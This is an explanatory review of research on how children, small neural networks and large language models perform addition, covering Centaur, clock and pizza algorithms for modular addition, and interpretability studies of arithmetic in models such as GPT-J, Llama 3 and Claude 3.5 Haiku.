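Here k is the number of options. For example, with two options and an original score of 0.44, an altered score of 0.48 gives R = 0.84, which was the average R when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. With only the choices left, R was −0.26.

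In most experiments, these models clearly don't rely on past choices alone. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, since a model can also do badly because its training contained no vague text of this kind. Oh and Gobet did not run the test on Centaur, so Xie and Zhu's result for Centaur on particular tasks still stands.

Oh and Gobet also tested how well such models transfer to new experiments. On Psych-101, all fourteen of their fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three of the fourteen did so on 18 experiments from outside that dataset. Larger models transferred better, which is consistent with Centaur's better results. Still, training on 160 experiments evidently does not guarantee good predictions about a new one.

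Binz and colleagues do not seem to have answered these critics in print. Live Science asked them about one of the later studies for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. They have continued to enlarge the data with Psych-201, introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which covers 208,021 participants and includes several studies of development and of different cultures. More varied data could improve the predictions, but it would not answer the objection that predictions don't explain behaviour.

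### What a good predictor is for

Bowers and colleagues (2025) make that objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argue that even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test, it is unclear what anyone would have learned about the mind. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) calls it a fallacy to infer a shared mechanism from matching responses. Orr and colleagues think Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". They add that the same method could fit people whose memories grew stronger with time, or who remembered long lists better than short ones, although a theory of memory should rule such people out.

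Binz and colleagues claim less than some of these replies suggest. They present Centaur as a step towards a theory and show how it can help to find one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them well. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the new model missed. In these cases people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues then revised the model, in a form that a person can read, to combine the number of good ratings with the experts' reliability. This lowered its misfit score from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's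 72.5.

Oh and Gobet recommend this use for all such models. A good predictor estimates the noise ceiling, the most that any theory could predict given how much people's behaviour varies by chance. In Groen's study of first graders, the min strategy explained at most 52% of the variance in any one child's times, and Groen could not tell how much of the rest was chance. If a predictor trained on thousands of children had reached 55%, there would have been little left to explain, whereas 80% would have shown him that his model was missing something. He would still have had to find out that the children were switching strategies.

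## How small networks trained on addition reach the answer

Groen had to infer each child's method from response times because he couldn't interrupt a sum halfway through and change the number the child had reached. Researchers can intervene in this way on a neural network. They can run it on 3+6, run it again with only one activation altered, and see whether the answer is still 9. Experiments can therefore test claims about the steps a small network trained only on addition takes to reach its answer.

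### Reading, removing and copying

The simplest method is to test what information the activations contain. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network picks out the larger number, as a child does when she uses the min strategy. The researcher records the activations on many sums and fits a formula, called a probe, that predicts the larger number from them. If the probe also works on new sums, the activations contain this information. But the network may not use it, since any network that receives a 3 and a 6 has enough information to determine which is larger, whatever it does next. Similarly, a child's moving fingers don't prove that she is counting, because they may move while she recalls the answer.

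Another method is to remove a component, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average over many sums. This is like asking the child to sit on her hands. If the answers get worse, the component was probably contributing to them. But we can't tell from this what it contributed, and a network can also fail because the change produces a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur.

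Researchers can run a more specific test, called activation patching, by copying activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If a group of units encodes the second number, copying their activations from a run on 3+5 into a run on 3+6 should change the answer from 9 to 8. Random damage might produce an 8 once, but it would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer on hundreds of sums.

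Removal and copying are interventions that change something inside the network while the input and weights stay the same, so any change in the output is an effect of the intervention. A probe changes nothing, so it can only show that an activation correlates with some quantity. None of this settles whether interventions can single out one process.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used reading and removal to work out how a small network adds modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again from 0, like the hours on a clock. So 3+6 is still 9, but 60+70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

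The network was a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds a and b in four steps:

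1. It turns each number n into a position on a circle, with coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle.
2. It combines the two positions by the trigonometric identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.
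4. It does this for several frequencies, adds up the results for each c, and gives the answer with the highest total.

A clock face illustrates the second step. With twelve numbers and k = 1, each number takes up 30 degrees, so 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1), and 6 is at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give the coordinates of their sum as 0×(−1) − 1×0 = 0 and 1×(−1) + 0×0 = −1. The point (0, −1) is at 270 degrees, the position of 9.

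The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives cos(w(a+b−c)) for four possible answers to 3+6, with all five frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

| Possible answer to 3+6 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
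|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 106 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14, the answer 1 scores 0.998, almost as much as 9. Frequency 35 rules out 1 but gives 106 a high score, and frequency 52 lowers the total for 106.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the scores. They measured performance by the average of −ln p, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and random guessing would give about 4.7. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made performance significantly worse, while removing any other did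 no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the average from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007.

These tests show which frequencies the answer depends on, but they change only the final scores, not the steps that lead to them. To test an earlier step, Nanda and colleagues identified ten patterns in the activations of the network's main layer, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When they removed only these patterns, the network's error score rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing. Performance improved slightly when they kept these patterns and removed everything else in the layer.

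Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each had their own three or four key frequencies, and removing frequencies had the same effects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, replicated the result on addition modulo 113, though two of them had also worked on the original study. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the number of frequencies depends on how the network learns. Recovering 95% of a network's accuracy took an average of 6.7 frequencies after standard training and 9.3 after training with a different learning rule.

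Nanda and colleagues also tested the network during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it could do its training sums without the key frequencies, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes it depended on these frequencies more and more, although its answers to the training sums stayed the same. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the circle method because memorised answers need larger weights. The network therefore moved from something like retrieval to calculation, the opposite of children's usual move from counting to recall.

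### The clock and the pizza

Two trained networks can also reach the same answers by different steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. They found that some networks used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, while others used a different one. They named the first method the clock and the second the pizza.

Both methods place a and b on a circle. The clock adds their angles, which involves multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The pizza method takes the point halfway between them, which requires no multiplication. This point lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza, and its coordinates follow from two standard identities:

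(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × sin(w(a+b)/2)

The last factor in each line gives a direction, at half the angle of a+b. The factor they share, cos(w(a−b)/2), determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and it depends on the difference between the two numbers. To get the answer, the network still has to double the angle. It can do this approximately without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The scores for each possible answer c are then:

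clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For the right answer, cos(w(a+b−c)) is 1. The clock therefore gives it the same score whatever the two numbers are, but the pizza gives it a score that depends on a−b. Here are four sums that make nine on a twelve-hour clock face, again with k = 1:

| Sum | Difference | Clock's score for 9 | Pizza's score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4+5 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
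| 3+6 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2+7 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1+8 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |

Children's solution times separate count-all from the min strategy in much the same way. A network performs the same number of operations on every sum, so its computation time can't distinguish between methods, but its scores can be used instead.

With only one circle, the pizza method can't add numbers that are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so it can't show whether the answer is 8 or 10. A network can make up for this by combining several circles.

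Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that both added perfectly. One was a standard transformer, whose attention step sets how much weight each part of the input gets. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it gave both numbers equal weight. They then measured how much the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, a−b, on a scale from 0 (the difference determines the score) to 1 (it has no influence). The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

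Another test measured how the scores changed when the position of a or b moved slightly. If a network uses only the midpoint, moving a has the same effect as moving b. If it uses the clock method, the effect of moving one number depends on the position of the other. The two effects were 99% alike in the network with fixed attention and 33% alike in the standard one.

The most direct evidence came from removing all but one circle. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero when the two numbers being added differed by certain amounts, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variance in the remaining scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit alone could not have identified the method. With three circles kept, the fixed-attention network got 91% of sums right and the standard network got them all right.

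Zhong and colleagues could also move networks from the pizza method to the clock method by gradually increasing the influence of attention. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Children's strategies also vary, but a child may count on one trial and recall the answer on the next, whereas a trained network applies the same weights every time. A single network may still run several versions of a method in parallel, and Zhong and colleagues think some networks combine clocks and pizzas.

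The two methods don't cover every network. Of the networks that learned to add perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 9 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 9 when divided by 13. Someone who knows only the two remainders can list the numbers in that range that leave each one,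 then find the number that appears on both lists.

On this account, each frequency gives the network a rough version of such a list. For 3+6, frequency 14 gives high scores to numbers separated by steps of 8, such as 1, 9 and 17, and frequency 35 gives them to numbers separated by steps of 42, such as 9 and 51. The right answer, 9, is on every list, and a wrong answer is unlikely to be on all of them.

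McCracken and colleagues found that nearly all first-layer units in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention follow the same simple formula, which adds a wave that depends on a to a wave that depends on b. When they replaced the units with fitted formulas, including more complicated ones for the later layers of transformers, the networks generally remained accurate. Their theory also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held over a wide range of moduli.

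A later study by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the clock could work in theory but does not arise in practice. The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and looked at all the first-layer units for one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed a flat disc, as midpoints would, rather than the circle the clock would produce. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks.

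If they are right, Zhong and colleagues' account of the standard network was mistaken about an intermediate step. But the two networks can't be alike in every respect, because Zhong and colleagues also measured clear differences between them. Both may start from midpoints, and the standard network may then compensate better for the effect of a−b. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers some support for a process based on midpoints. In its two-layer network, each unit handled one frequency, and the shift of its output wave was twice the shift of its input wave, as expected if the network has to double an angle.

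Whether the clock and the pizza count as different processes depends on how finely we tell processes apart. They are different by Buller's definition, because their intermediate states, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, don't match one for one. The pizza represents 4+5 and 3+6 by points at different distances from the centre, while the clock gives both sums the same point. Pylyshyn's test, which compares how the number of steps changes with the input, can't separate them because each takes the same number of steps for every input.

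McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean the whole network's strategy, while Zhong and colleagues use it to mean the computation on each circle. McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's computational level, so different steps could implement it. Their description is still more specific than "the network adds", because it would not fit a network that counted or looked up each answer.

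For children as well as networks, the right level of detail in describing a method depends on what someone wants to know. Count-all and the min strategy are both counting, and a teacher who wants to know whether a child has memorised a sum needs no more detail than that. Predicting whether the child will take longer over 3+6 than 8+1 requires knowing which strategy she uses. For networks, the abstract description is enough to predict how many frequencies a larger modulus requires, while the difference between clock and pizza predicts which sums will fail when only one circle is left.

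### Carries and runs of nines

Children do ordinary addition rather than addition modulo 113, and they write larger numbers with several digits. Philip Quirke and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that does this kind of addition, and broke its task into three basic parts: adding the two digits in each column, detecting whether a column produces a carry, and detecting whether a column adds up to exactly 9.

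Columns that add up to 9 matter because they pass on any carry they receive. In 347+256, the right-hand column makes 13 and the middle one makes 9. The carry from the right turns the 9 into a 10, which sends another carry to the left, so the answer is 603. A person who works from right to left meets these carries one at a time. The network writes the answer from the left, so it has to account for 7+6 before it can write the 6 in 603.

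Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, used the same subtasks to compare a network's learning with that of people. They trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums and tracked its errors on three groups of problems. It learned fastest where it only had to add the digits in a column, more slowly where it had to use a carry from the next column, and most slowly and unevenly where a carry also had to pass through to another column. It learned the last digit of the answer, which never depends on a carry, before the other digits.

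Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners. Their evidence is weak, because they collected no data from people and relied on the general finding that learners master easier tasks first. A network can't reliably get 13 from 7+5+1 until it can add 7 and 5, so almost any learner would master these sums in much the same order. Their measure also tracks errors on different types of sum, and doesn't show which steps the network takes.

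Qiu and colleagues examined the network's attention heads, the parts that select which digits to combine. They report that each head covers only three neighbouring digits, too few to track a carry through a long run of columns that each sum to nine. In 3447+2556, for example, the leading 6 of 6003 depends on a carry from three columns away. A network that could use only three columns for each digit would get more than 1% of random five-digit sums wrong, but Qiu and colleagues report 99.9% accuracy with three heads and 100% with four. The network must therefore get some information about distant carries in a way that their attention maps don't show.

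Removing heads would be a better test, but Qiu and colleagues report it only for multiplication by a single digit. Each of the three heads in that model mattered most for a different subtask. Removing the main head for carries raised the average loss (again −ln p) from almost zero to 7.8. Qiu and colleagues call the effect of the other two heads minor, but removing one raised the loss to 0.98 and removing the other raised it to 1.26. At those losses, the model typically gives the right digit a probability of 38% and 28%, so the heads divide the subtasks less neatly than Qiu and colleagues' description suggests.

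The same network got 89.8% of these multiplications right when it wrote the answer from the left and 99.8% when it started from the right, as people do on paper. Writing from the right lets it use the digits it has already written to work out the next carry. People benefit for a similar reason, but so could any system that has to handle carries. A one-layer network trained only on arithmetic is also a poor guide to how a large language model adds, although there is evidence that some of those models use a version of the clock.

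## How large language models add

When a language model answers 36+59 directly, it produces "95" in one pass through its layers, as the small networks do. Unlike them, it has billions of weights and learned arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text. Researchers have looked for the steps of addition in more than a dozen such models, and their accounts seem incompatible. In one account, the model adds by rotating numbers like the hands of a clock. In another, it has no algorithm for adding. In a third, it estimates the total and works out the last digit separately.

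### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models represent every number and answer in these sums as a single token.

In all three models, the activations for a number a closely followed a pattern with nine terms: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, and this helix has four circles that share one line. Unlike the frequencies used by the small networks that learned addition modulo 113, these periods suit base ten well. For example, all numbers with the same last digit have the same position on the circle with period 10.

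The clock method adds the two angles on each circle. For 36+59, this gives:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95 and not 195 |

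The line alone would be enough if the activations were exact. But neighbouring numbers are close together on the line, and only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 96. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because circles are more accurate, and report preliminary evidence that GPT-J would do much worse with the line alone.

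"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's 4,096 activations with values calculated from a nine-term helix for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Copying the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, while a nine-term curve without circles raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

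In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position in the text. Units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two numbers, which is the step where the clock and pizza methods differ. Their evidence for what goes into this step and what comes out is therefore stronger than their evidence that the step is a clock. They also say that the clock could be "one method of an ensemble", because the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

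### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual units, often called neurons, in similar models. They argue that the models do arithmetic with many neurons rather than a single algorithm. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of certain answers. For example, one neuron responds to results from 4 to 6 and gives its largest boosts to "5", "005" and "05". They call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

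As an invented example, suppose that 36+59 activates three neurons. The first adds a point to every answer in the 90s, the second to every multiple of 5 and the third to every odd number.

| Possible answer | In the 90s | Multiple of 5 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 97 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The highest total goes to 95, although none of the three neurons picks it out alone.

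A neuron that responds to answers in the 90s needs information about the sum, which the helix could supply. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to each of GPT-J's 4,587 most influential neurons, using straight lines and waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that mainly follows the wave with period 2 could be active for every odd sum, and one that mainly follows the wave with period 100 could be active for a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as heuristics, so the two studies may describe the same neurons. The researchers disagree about whether these neurons together carry out one rule.

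In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the same neurons to add when a sum appears in digits, in a word problem or in Python code. They ranked the neurons of three Llama models by their effect on the answer in each format. The rankings for the three formats overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. The researchers then took sums that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition errors, while copying those of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

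Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, and that a model fails when this circuit is in the wrong state. But they copied activations at the last position from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could decode the answer there by layer 19. Activations that already encode 95 would produce "95" even if the model had added the numbers earlier and in a different way. Most of the labels they gave to the shared addition neurons also describe the result rather than the numbers being added. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share the last steps in producing the answer, but weaker evidence that the model adds the numbers in the same way for each format.

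### Two paths through 36+59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second model to imitate parts of Haiku. The second model uses 30 million "features", units that are usually inactive and easier to interpret than neurons. They then used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to find which features influenced which others.

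The trace has two paths that run at the same time:

1. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together the two paths give 95. The rough estimate only has to be between 90 and 100, because 95 is then the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 92 would lead to 95, but an estimate of 88 would lead to 85. So if the exact path works and the rough one fails, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten. A child who counts up from 59 and loses her place is more likely to be off by one or two.

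At school, children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add 3, 5 and 1. Haiku describes this method when asked how it got the answer, but the trace contains no such carry. The exact path gives only the last digit, and the rough path accounts for the carry by using the whole numbers.

The step from 6 and 9 to a final digit of 5 works like a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues think the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. The model retrieves this result in the middle of a calculation, so its addition here uses both memory and calculation.

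The same lookup feature is active in texts that contain no written sum. In one academic citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959+36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6+9 with the one for 9+9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9+9 ends in 8.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that its published examples are the successes. It also records how each addition feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the features aren't peculiar to 36+59. But a detailed trace of one sum doesn't show that Haiku adds every pair of numbers this way.

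### Separate digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that models work on the units, tens and hundreds separately. They used three-digit sums with no carries and, for each column, looked for neurons whose activations depended on that column's two digits. They then copied the activations of a group of these neurons from one sum to another. The model normally answers 578 to 347+231 and 773 to 261+512. When they copied the activations of the units neurons from the second sum into the first, the answer to the first became 573.

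But the swap often failed. This table shows the share of 200 pairs of sums in which only the intended digit changed.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The groups were also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in each layer studied in Llama 3 8B. Still, swapping that many neurons at random would probably not change one digit without changing the other two.

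Carries seem to depend on something other than the units neurons. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of these neurons from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, into 347+231. The model's answer shifted mainly from 578 towards 572. If the copied activations had included the carry, it would have shifted towards 582. In a small follow-up, they found neurons within the digit groups that fit Nikankin and colleagues' description. One in the units group responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group responds to results in the 900s. They suggest that the heuristics may be parts of the digit circuits.

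### Carries as a matter of degree

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a model might handle carries. The researchers had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Like the small networks that learned column addition, this model writes its answer from the left.

Take their smaller example, 123+392+136. The hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. To write the first digit, the model needs to know how much the columns on the right will carry over:

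14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5+1 = 6, and the answer is 651. Wen and colleagues argue that the model represents the quantity before rounding, here 1.51, with some noise, rather than simply a carry of 0, 1 or 2. If so, mistakes should be common when this quantity is close to a whole number and rare when it is near a half.

The errors followed this pattern. A formula with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05 explained 80% of the variance in the error rates. For 3447+2556, the quantity for the first digit is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003, barely above the threshold. With noise of that size, the model would miss the carry and write 5 instead of 6 about 48% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, because Wen and colleagues estimated the noise from much longer sums.

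Wen and colleagues also shifted the final-layer activations in the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one, and the next digit changed accordingly. Cases close to the threshold needed a smaller shift than cases far from it. This supports their claim that the carry varies continuously, though they don't say which neurons or attention heads compute it.

### Tracing the answer through the layers

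Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct to find where the answer appears. The probes could detect the form of the sum, such as a+b or a+a, by about layer 14. They could decode the carries and the result almost perfectly by layer 19, and the separate digits of the result after about layer 25. To find when the model could produce the answer, Yan also treated each layer as if it were the last and converted its activations into a prediction. The right answer first became the top prediction somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

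Yan takes this order as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than recalling it. But a probe would also find the result in the middle layers if the model had looked it up there. Each probe for the result also only had to distinguish sums within a range such as 500 to 509, which differ just in their last digit. The layers do agree with other work on closely related models. Baeumel and colleagues placed the digit circuits of Llama 3 8B in layers 15 to 24, and Naganna and colleagues could first read most answers at layer 19 in all three formats.

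In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) converted GPT-NeoX-20B's intermediate activations into predictions in the same way. When all the numbers were below 100, the right answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction by layers 32 to 34. With numbers up to 520, it appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the clear top prediction only in the last layer. They suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums. Alternatively, it could use the same mechanism for both and need fewer layers for easy sums.

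### Which accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the same process in different amounts of detail. The circle with period 10 carries the same information as Haiku's exact path, and the line and the largest circle could supply Haiku's rough estimate. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be described as part of the exact path, a digit circuit or the bag of heuristics. Yan's four stages describe when information becomes readable, and would fit any of these accounts.

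The studies of carries are also compatible with the two paths. In both cases, the model combines an exact result for one column with a rough estimate of a larger quantity. If Haiku's estimate is too low, its tens digit will be one too small, the same error Qwen3-4B makes when it misses a carry.

The accounts conflict over how the models produce the tens digit. In the trace of Haiku, it comes from an estimate of the whole sum. In Llama 3, Baeumel and colleagues could sometimes change the tens digit without changing the hundreds, which would be hard to do if both came from the same estimate. But the Haiku trace covered one two-digit addition with a carry, while the Llama 3 tests covered many three-digit additions without carries. Someone would have to run both tests on one model to settle the matter.

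Whether a language model uses an algorithm to add is partly a question of terminology, as it was for the clock and the pizza. A more useful test of an account is whether it predicts the model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues have made the most progress here, because their account predicts which sums the model is most likely to get wrong.

### How old and how small the models are

Most of these models are small by current standards, and some are several years old. The table leaves out Nikankin and colleagues, who used models much like those in the first row.

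| Study | Main models | Released | Weights, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1-8B | 2021 to 2024 | 6 to 8 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | Not published |
| Baeumel and colleagues, *Modular Arithmetic* | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 7 to 70 |
| Yan | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2024 | 8 |
| Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann | GPT-2 XL, GPT-NeoX-20B | 2019 and 2022 | 1.5 and 20 |
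| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 2024 | 1 to 8 |

These results don't show how the frontier models of 2026 add, and they vary even among the models in the table. Swapping a digit worked about half as often in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B version, and the helix for the sum mattered less in the most accurate of Kantamneni and Tegmark's three models. The results also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 8B has to produce all three digits of 578 at once, while Gemma 2 produces the 5 first. Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons in Gemma sensitive to the units column at that point, which makes sense because Gemma can compute the units later.

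### Are these strategies?

Count-all and the min strategy are separate strategies because a child can get from 3+6 to 9 using either one alone. Haiku's two paths are parts of one process because neither answers 36+59 on its own. The rough path gives "about 92" and the exact path gives "ends in 5".

The paths also combine differently from a child's strategies. In Siegler's programs, a child picks one strategy on each attempt, so the chance of an answer is an average over strategies, weighted by how often she uses each. A network adds the paths' scores before converting them into probabilities, which in effect multiplies the probabilities that each path would give on its own. For illustration, the next table assumes that the two paths contribute separate scores and that only four answers are possible.

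| Answer | Rough path alone | Exact path alone | Picking one path at random | Adding the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1% | 49% | 25% | 3% |
| 94 | 33% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 95 | 33% | 49% | 41% | 93% |
| 96 | 33% | 1% | 17% | 2% |

A child who picked one of these methods at random would usually be wrong. Adding the scores from both methods works well, because only 95 scores highly on both. Since both paths contribute to every trial, a researcher can't sort the trials by path the way Siegler sorted children's trials by strategy.

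A model could still have a repertoire of strategies if it used different processes on different sums. Lindsey and colleagues found something close to this outside arithmetic. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku works out "Texas" and then "Austin", but it also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Either route could produce the answer, so the two are more like separate strategies than the paths for 36+59 are. However, Haiku uses both routes at once.

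There is some evidence that processing varies with the problem, as children's strategies do. Small sums settle earlier in GPT-NeoX-20B, and a neuron that responds to results in the 900s contributes nothing to 3+6. But it is hard to tell from this whether the method changes or only the numbers passing through it, and averages make it harder. When a swap of units neurons works on 51% of sums in Llama 3 8B, the model may use those neurons in the same way on every sum, with the swap sometimes too weak to change the answer, or it may add by another method on the other 49%. Groen's averages left the same question open about children. Sorting the sums by type would be a first step towards answering it.

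The evidence that the model chooses between methods is weaker still. Given (4+5)×3, Haiku computes 9, and features that recognise the type of expression help it to use the 9 as a step towards 27 instead of giving it as the answer. These features affect how the model uses the 9 but not how it adds 4 and 5. For questions about people, Haiku has something like Siegler's confidence criterion. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in a question about an invented person, Haiku answered with a random sport. A similar check on sums could lead a model to use another method when its confidence in an answer was low, but their trace of 36+59 shows no such check.

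### Writing out the steps or calling a calculator

A language model more plausibly chooses between whole ways of responding. It can answer 36+59 at once, write out a chain of thought, or send the sum to a calculator program if its developers have connected one. Each can produce 95 without the others, so together they meet the definition of a repertoire. If the direct answer corresponds to retrieval, the other two are the model's closest equivalents to backup strategies.

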